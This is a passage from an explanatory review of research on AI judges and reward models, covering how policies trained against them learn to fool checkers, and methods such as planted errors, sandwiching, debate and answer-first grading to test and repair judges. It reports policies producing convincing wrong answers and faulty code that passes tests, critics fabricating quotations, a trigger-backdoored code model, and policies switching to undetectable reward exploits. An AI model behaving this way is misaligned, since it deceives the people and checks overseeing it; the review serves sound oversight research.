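| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The checkers tried at least as hard, writing slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But those programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test a checker wrote.

The story results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories short. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers for sounding right.

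Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general preference model, using Llama 3.1, full stories and room to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories off again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two set-ups, but they found that about 30% of the programming problems were also cut off.

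The people in Wen and colleagues' study had the story in front of them, but they still accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The experiment shows that a policy can become more convincing to people when its reward can't detect the truth. It gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. When it does, human labels are a poor standard for an AI judge. If people accept 65% of the wrong answers, a judge that correctly rejects them will look too strict when compared with the human labels.

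### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

More than three minutes and access to sources may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated which option was right, then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its true accuracy was 75%. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

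Participants got 74% of the questions right without the suggestions and 73% with them. Ten people who did the research without AI help also got 73%. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. People may have become surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in its explanation. The questions were hard, so misleading search results may also have contributed.

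Confirmation bias can also make a check on a judge unreliable. To validate the AI judge in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read its scores and its reasoning, then marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable. They called 97.5% reasonable. They might have endorsed fewer if they had graded the reports before seeing the judge's scores.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes how a cue about the expected verdict can influence which evidence an AI judge looks for and how it interprets that evidence. On tasks with an automatic check, the experimenters could tell when a cue had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. On tasks without one, they could measure how far verdicts moved but could not always tell whether the changes made them worse.

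### Planted errors

A developer can create labels by inserting known errors into sound texts, then check whether the judge finds the errors. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as inventing a plausible statistic, reversing cause and effect, or removing the hedges from a cautious claim. Nobody has to grade the whole text, because the developer knows what changed.

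Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding sentences. AI reviewers still did poorly at finding the contradictions. A judge that misses such conspicuous errors is probably weak, but one that finds them may still miss subtler mistakes.

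*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured the difference on clinical notes. The same judge scored 0.94 on constructed errors and 0.83 on physician-curated ones. Omissions were much harder to detect, and the best versions of the judge found only 25% to 37% of the planted ones. The judge raised far more alarms on real notes, both true and false, so a cut-off chosen on planted errors would have been wrong. False alarms were also difficult to count, because the share of real notes with something worth reporting ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewers were.

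Planted errors can look natural to people and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the model-written faulty programs for student work, but the model's bugs were tidier and less varied than the students'.

Wen and colleagues found a more drastic failure of transfer when they tested a detector that reads a model's internal states. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but did little better than guessing on the model whose programs had become more convincing through training. This may be because deliberate sabotage leaves an internal signal that an ordinary mistake doesn't.

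Planted errors can still reveal real gaps. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults planted in the work of clinical AI agents, but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The checker then found nine skipped checks that nobody had planted, among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted.

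Planted errors, like an anchor set, stay fixed as a policy trains, so they can't show that the policy is drifting towards errors the judge misses.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed a test in 2021 in which non-experts work with a model on questions too hard for them, and experts then grade the results. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts, the same procedure might work on questions that no expert can answer. A developer could test an AI judge by putting it in place of the non-experts.

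In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who talked to a language model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they didn't.

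That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even though the person never assesses the model's reasoning. Suppose a model gets 75% of two-option questions right, while a person knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring 60%. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, the pair scores 80%, provided the person's knowledge is unrelated to the model's mistakes. If the model already knows everything the person knows, the pair scores only 75%.

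Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which people were unlikely to have this advantage. In an experiment, 192 participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model, which scored 75% by itself. A sandwiching test should therefore compare people's assisted score with the score they would get by accepting every answer from the model, as well as with their unaided score. Sandwiching also requires experts who grade reliably, so it can't directly test a judge on questions that are too hard for those experts.

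### Debate

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Kenton and colleagues had a single model play both roles for a weaker judge, which read the solution and the critique and then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when it was rewarded using the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which was the larger benefit because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

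The critic could mislead the judge too. In early experiments with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solution's writer reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

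In another experiment, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge which were right. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. In one setting from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop might be due to chance (p = 0.068). Without labels, a developer would have seen both judges change their verdicts but could not have told which one had improved.

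So debate is better at helping a judge than at measuring one. It can still supply some labels if the critic claims a specific error, such as a wrong sum or a quotation that isn't in the source, because a person or a program can check that claim without grading the whole answer.

### Agreement between judges

Agreement between judges is the easiest substitute for an answer key, since it needs no labels. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) tested it on criteria for grading financial reports. When three AI judges disagreed about an item, the human experts also disagreed 60% of the time, so disagreement between AI judges is a useful warning. The AI judges also agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, which the paper cites as support for relying on unanimous AI verdicts when selecting criteria.

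A unanimous verdict is more reliable than a single judge's only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are unanimous in 52% of cases and right in 98% of those. If they all make the same errors, they are always unanimous but still right only 80% of the time. Models share many errors, and even the mixed panel in Zhou's experiments accepted most of the policy's wrong answers after training.

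Some studies use other models' verdicts as the answer key. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the "gold" verdict is the majority vote of three stronger models, so a judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with that panel. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that clustered errors can even raise a standard measure of reliability.

### What could be checked in a research report?

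Suppose a judge has to grade an AI's report on whether a four-day week reduces staff turnover. The table shows how each method could test the judge on five of the report's claims.

| Claim | Planted errors | Sandwiching | Debate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cited trial covered 40 firms | Change the number | Experts check the source | The critic quotes the source | Adds little, since the source settles it |
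| Turnover fell by 12% on average | Alter a step in the calculation | Experts redo the calculation | The critic points to the wrong step | Adds little, since a program can check it |
| The shorter week caused the fall | Remove a caveat | Experts grade the reasoning, but may disagree | The critic suggests another cause | Disagreement signals doubt |
| The report covers every important study | Delete a study | Experts name missing studies that they know | The critic names a missing study | All the judges may overlook the same study |
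| Most firms should adopt a four-day week | No clear error to plant | Experts may want different things | The critic raises costs that the report ignored | Shows shared preferences, not correctness |

The methods cover the first two claims well. They test the judge on causation only as far as experts can settle the question, and on missing studies only if someone knows those studies exist. None of them provides a correct answer for the recommendation, or for how heavily to weigh a weak causal argument against accurate figures.

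Experiments on such reports suggest that judges have trouble with the checkable parts too. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), the most common type of error, at 63.5%, was judging a report on features outside the rubric's main criteria. Judges also tended to favor dense tables without checking whether the data were correct or traceable.

A good rubric can bring scores close to expert opinion. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), the scores for 72 reports had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 with independent expert assessments, but these were reports that experts could assess. *DEER* (2025) gives its judges expert-written guidance for each task, because the judges may otherwise miss subtle errors and omissions. Experts can't write such guidance when none of them knows what to look for.

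### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

None of these studies shows that a judge's success on checkable tasks predicts its competence on uncheckable ones. Showing this directly would require labels for the uncheckable tasks, and those are missing. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their results is whether debate also helps on tasks without answer keys. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones where no objective answer exists.

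Predicting when a judge will be fooled is difficult even within one task whose answers can be checked. Wang looked for a measurement, taken before training, that would predict how badly a policy would later fool a judge. Wang picked the most promising one and committed to the predictions before training a policy against three new judges. The chosen measurement put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order. Ordinary AUC got all three right, but a random ordering would do so one time in six.

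Checkable tasks may also be unusual in ways that help a judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examined 28 tasks to see how much of people's shared preferences could be captured by written criteria and by automatic checks. Where written criteria captured less, automatic checks usually did too (a rank correlation of 0.63). Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined, because a preference counts as checkable only if someone can put it into words. Preferences in code, mathematics and law were relatively easy to capture both ways, while those in peer review were among the hardest. A judge that does well on mathematics may therefore be relying on clear criteria that peer review doesn't offer.

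Developers could test a weaker claim by hiding the answer key to a task, choosing a judge using only the four substitutes, and then using the key to check their choice. For forecasts and proposed experiments, the later results would serve as the key. Repeated success on varied tasks would be some evidence that the substitutes work on similar tasks without a key. It would be weaker evidence about alignment, because models may recognise tests and change their behaviour.

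## Can lost competence be restored?

A developer can often restore a judge if someone or something can check the answers. A judge that has only become too lenient needs a new threshold, while one that never had the necessary skill needs labels from outside. But a policy that has already trained on the judge's bad verdicts keeps the habits they rewarded, and these may be hard to train away, even with a better judge.

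### Resetting the threshold

The easiest repair is to change the score an answer needs to be accepted. This requires no training, only graded scores and a labelled sample of the policy's current outputs to choose the new cut-off.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a lenient judge and a judge with lower sensitivity each accepted 180 of the 300 wrong answers. Suppose the developer raises both judges' cut-offs until each accepts 30 wrong answers, as the original judge did. The figures again assume bell curves of equal width.

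| | Correct answers accepted, of 700 | Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, before the reset | 699 | 180 | 0.40 |
| Lenient judge, after the reset | 665 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Judge with lower sensitivity, before the reset | 665 | 180 | 0.35 |
| Judge with lower sensitivity, after the reset | 381 | 30 | 0.44 |
| Judge with lower sensitivity, best possible cut-off | 530 | 73 | 0.51 |

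The lenient judge is now as good as the original. The other judge rejects almost half of the correct answers, and even at its best cut-off it remains far below the original 0.85.

A new threshold is therefore more likely to help after a change of prompt or model version than after a policy has learned to exploit the judge. None of the fixed thresholds that Zhou tried separated the trained policy's convincing wrong answers from its correct ones.

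### Going back to an earlier judge

If training has damaged the judge's weights, the developer can load a copy saved before the damage. This takes almost no compute, but it discards anything useful the judge has since learned about the policy's newer outputs and brings back the judge's original blind spots. It also doesn't help a frozen judge, because its weights haven't changed.

A compromise is to merge the two versions by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of successes, describes this as a common way to recover general skills that a model lost in specialised training, such as following instructions after fine-tuning for robotics. Direct tests are less encouraging. *CapTrack* (2026) merged models trained on legal tasks with their original versions. With every merging method tested, giving more weight to the original preserved more of the old skills but lost more of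 the legal ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), mixing in even a little of the earlier model made two of three models worse, perhaps because the weights had moved too far apart.

None of these tests involved grading. A developer who merges two judges would have to check the merged judge on both the anchors and the policy's current outputs.

### Changing how the judge grades

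A judge that grades badly may still have the skill it needs. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The knowledge itself seems unlikely to have disappeared so quickly. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore lost performance. These results concern language models in general, but they are a good reason to try a new grading procedure before retraining a judge.

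If the developer knows what the judge gets wrong, a warning in the prompt may be enough. Authority bias is the tendency to trust an answer because it cites an authority. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a prompt that described this bias raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a test of it from 51% to 75%. On a test of the preference for long answers, accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when the model gave a verdict, criticised it for that bias and graded again.

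Other judges lack information rather than skill. A judge that never sees the source can't tell whether a summary is faithful to it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that using a more capable judge didn't make up for missing evidence. On two of three datasets, a system that revised its work using reports from a judge without the evidence ended up worse than it began. Supplying the evidence usually helped, but giving judges the source text lowered their accuracy on two of the language pairs in a translation test.

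### Answering before grading

Zhou found a much larger recovery on the mathematics problems where training had inflated the judge's verdicts. When told to solve each problem itself, Qwen3 4B had still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then changed the order of the steps so that the judge, which could still see the policy's answer, had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. Its verdict was "accept" only if they matched. With this change, the model accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time.

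This test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is only about one wrong answer. On the full set of 1,319 questions, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted 97% of correct answers, and it accepted 1.2% of wrong ones before the policy's training and 1.0% afterwards. Its discrimination was 0.96 both times, compared with 0.06 for ordinary grading after training. Making Llama 3.1 8B answer first also restored its discrimination, from 0.08 to 0.91.

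The method also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed.

Qwen3 4B had regraded answers from the two inflated Gemma runs. When it solved the problems first, its false-positive rate on those answers fell from more than 60% to at most 1%. The solving judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens here, while the ordinary judge had only 256, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the difference.

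There is a simple limit on how many wrong answers such a judge can accept. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is the same, and in that case its own answer must be wrong as well. So

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of about 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are often different numbers. The 71.9% under the earlier prompt is ten times the ceiling, which suggests that the judge wasn't really solving the problems independently, despite its instructions.

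Zhou's derivation assumes that the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's answer. A judge that sees the policy's answer and copies it would break this assumption, and its accuracy when working alone would no longer be a valid ceiling.

Common origin threatens the method even if the judge copies nothing, because a judge with high overall accuracy may still miss the same questions as the policy. Suppose the judge gets 70 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the policy misses 800, roughly as Zhou's did, the judge can accept at most 9% of the policy's wrong answers, even if the policy misses all 70 of those questions too. If the policy misses only 100, including those 70, the maximum rises to 70%. If the two models give the same wrong answer to half of those 70, the judge accepts 35% of the policy's wrong answers.

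Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. The main experiment could hardly have revealed this problem, because the policy got most questions wrong and the judge got few wrong.

### When the judge can't solve the task

If a judge answers each question itself before grading, it rejects correct answers to the questions it gets wrong. If the policy sometimes makes the same mistake, training will favour that mistake over the correct answer.

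Zhou saw the method fail in this way on programming problems. Judges first committed to a solution of their own, then picked their favourite of 16 programs. For Qwen3 8B, this reduced the gap between acceptance and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points. For Qwen3 1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. It was 66 points when the 1.7B judge had to write a complete program first.

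*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same weakness in a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for each of four small tasks over 12 rounds, and the two best programs from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests available during the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two tasks were too easy to produce any. The table shows the other two tasks, with two runs for each method.

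| Task | Faulty programs with high scores, ordinary grading | Faulty programs with high scores, answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed durations, so programs with the same fault scored well. In one run, the final programs passed two thirds of the hidden tests, as the judge's solution did, but their average score was 0.99.

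Gozel recommends checking whether a judge can solve the tasks before relying on answer-first grading, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, and the method did have trouble there. But Opus solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and answer-first grading still worked in both runs. This may have been luck, since the judge commits to a single solution per run. A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge of a particular task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than Opus, solved the interval task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs misled it under ordinary grading.

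The method also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers. It doesn't suit essays, because two good ones may have almost nothing in common. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

Developers who use standard software probably don't have this protection yet. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 suitable default configurations from eight evaluation frameworks. None made the judge answer the question first. Nine included an instruction to work step by step with the answer already in view, which is close to the prompt that failed in Zhou's experiment.

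### Retraining on outside labels

A new procedure can't give a judge a skill it lacks, but training on better labels may. The labels have to contain information that the judge doesn't already have. VeriFine gets it from experts, J-Zero from how the answers were produced, and Kongsilp's frozen reader from users' reactions. Retraining doesn't have to reduce the judge's general skill. Chu and colleagues' co-trained judge improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on a public test, with most of the gain on hard comparisons.

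*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated retraining with small reward models. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model chose the better one in place of people. The team trained a new reward model on these labels and then optimised the policy against it.

In the first round, policies that moved far from the original model received negative scores from the larger reward model. By the fourth round, policies could move equally far and still receive positive scores. Training on the labels from every round worked better than training on only the latest ones. However, gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

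### What model collapse explains

Research on model collapse, the decline that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs, helps explain why the new information must come from outside. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on unfiltered outputs makes a model's outputs less varied and less like the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the error stays bounded if developers keep the data from earlier rounds as they add more.

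*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's error can stay bounded without the model improving. When a model is retrained on its own outputs, more data reduces random noise, but nothing moves the model towards the truth. The paper therefore adds a verifier that accepts or rejects each output before the next round of training.

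Their theory covers linear regression, in which a model estimates unknown numbers from noisy data. The verifier has an estimate of its own and accepts outputs that are close enough to what that estimate predicts. If D₀ is the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's at the start, then after k rounds

Dₖ ≤ ρ²ᵏ D₀ + noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted outputs keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model converges on the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct.

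Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 7. If each round halves the distance between the two estimates, the model's moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then grows back towards 1. The model still ends up more accurate than it started, but stopping after two rounds would have been better. With a more biased verifier, the model could end up less accurate than it started.

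Experiments had similar results. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic. It scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so it supplied information the generator lacked. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued earlier or declined, and without a verifier it fell sharply.

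Language models show similar effects. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a measure of repetition rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when a model trained on its unfiltered outputs, but was only 0.35 after five rounds when software also checked the reasoning. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which a model rewarded itself by majority vote. Its answers and rewards improved at first, but the model collapsed suddenly after prolonged training.

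Fresh outside labels move a judge's estimate closer to the truth. If the labels come from the model it grades, the judge's estimate moves with the model's and does not correct it.

The analogy is limited, however, because Yi and colleagues' verifier is fixed and only filters what the model produces, while a policy in reinforcement learning shifts towards outputs that earn high rewards. The policy can therefore raise the judge's false-positive rate, an effect that filtering alone doesn't capture. Model collapse also concerns the quality and variety of a model's outputs, but the variety of a policy's outputs and the judge's ability to tell good outputs from bad can each decline without the other. The theory predicts how an imperfect judge affects the model it trains, but not how quickly the judge itself will lose competence.

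### Repairing the policy

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways to start the policy in each new round. When the policy continued from the previous round, it exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the larger reward model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite new reward models trained on fresh labels. Policies that restarted from the original model improved every round. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

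Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A judge can only reward good answers that the policy still produces. If a policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer, but if it is correct only 2% of the time, this falls to 15%. The policy learns nothing from a group with no correct answers, even with a perfect judge.

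*Rate or Fate?* (2026) expresses this slowdown mathematically. If p is the share of wrong answers and the judge is perfect, p falls at a rate proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

By this formula, a policy that is wrong 98% of the time improves about 35 times more slowly than one that is wrong 70% of the time. According to the theory, a policy trained with an imperfect judge improves if the judge's discrimination is positive and gets worse if it is negative. Any judge that is better than guessing would therefore eventually repair the policy, as long as its discrimination stays positive. Training against a judge can push its discrimination towards zero.

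A partial repair can also replace one fault with another. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when training penalised only the detectable ways of exploiting the reward, policies switched to undetectable ones. If a judge is retrained only on the errors found so far, the policies it grades could likewise switch to exploiting its remaining errors.

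The safest option is usually to restart from a copy of the policy saved before the judge began to fail, though this loses any real progress made since. Restarting doesn't guarantee that the repair will last. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired reward functions on new policies in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. The repaired functions produced nearly optimal policies in all three simulations at first, but performance in the blood-sugar task declined when training continued much longer than it had during the repair.

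### How to test recovery and relapse

No experiment described here damages a language-model judge through training, repairs it, and then resumes training to see whether the damage returns. Wolf and colleagues come close with reward models, but they train a new one each round and mainly measure the policy's quality, not how well the reward model separates good answers from bad.

*PromptOps* comes closest to answering this question for language-model judges. It had them score 500 turns from shopping conversations for qualities such as toxicity, and an optimiser periodically revised their prompts using human scores. After 214 turns, the mix of human scores changed abruptly. In one set of runs, the error of a judge based on GPT-5.4-nano was 54% below the original prompt's before the change, 8% above it immediately afterwards, and 32% below it by the end. All 12 set-ups beat the original prompt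 again by the end, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage.

This shows that a new prompt can help a judge recover from a change in what it grades. But the judge's weights never changed, no policy trained against it, and the correct scores arrived immediately after every turn. The revised prompts may also have fitted the earlier conversations too closely, so the first revisions could have caused part of the later loss.

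A direct test would use a task with a hidden answer key. The experimenters would save the original judge and policy, then train until the judge's discrimination on current outputs had fallen by a set amount. They would apply each repair to a separate copy of the damaged judge and leave one copy unrepaired. The immediate recovery would be

recovery = (repaired − damaged) / (original − damaged),

with all three discrimination scores measured on the same answers. If discrimination had fallen from 0.85 to 0.35 and the repair raised it to 0.70, recovery would be 70%. The experimenters should also measure AUC, in case the repair only moved the threshold.

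To measure relapse, they would resume training with each combination of judge and policy.

| | Damaged policy | Original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged judge | Shows whether the decline continues | Shows how quickly a fresh policy exploits the damaged judge |
| Repaired judge | Shows whether a better judge can repair the policy | Shows how long the repair lasts with a fresh start |

Training would have to continue for at least as long as it took to damage the judge. At regular intervals, the experimenters would measure the policy's accuracy and the judge's discrimination on new outputs, and have the judge regrade the anchors. They would need to run every combination several times. Zhou's Gemma policy inflated the judge's verdicts in only three of five runs, so a single run without a relapse could easily be due to chance.
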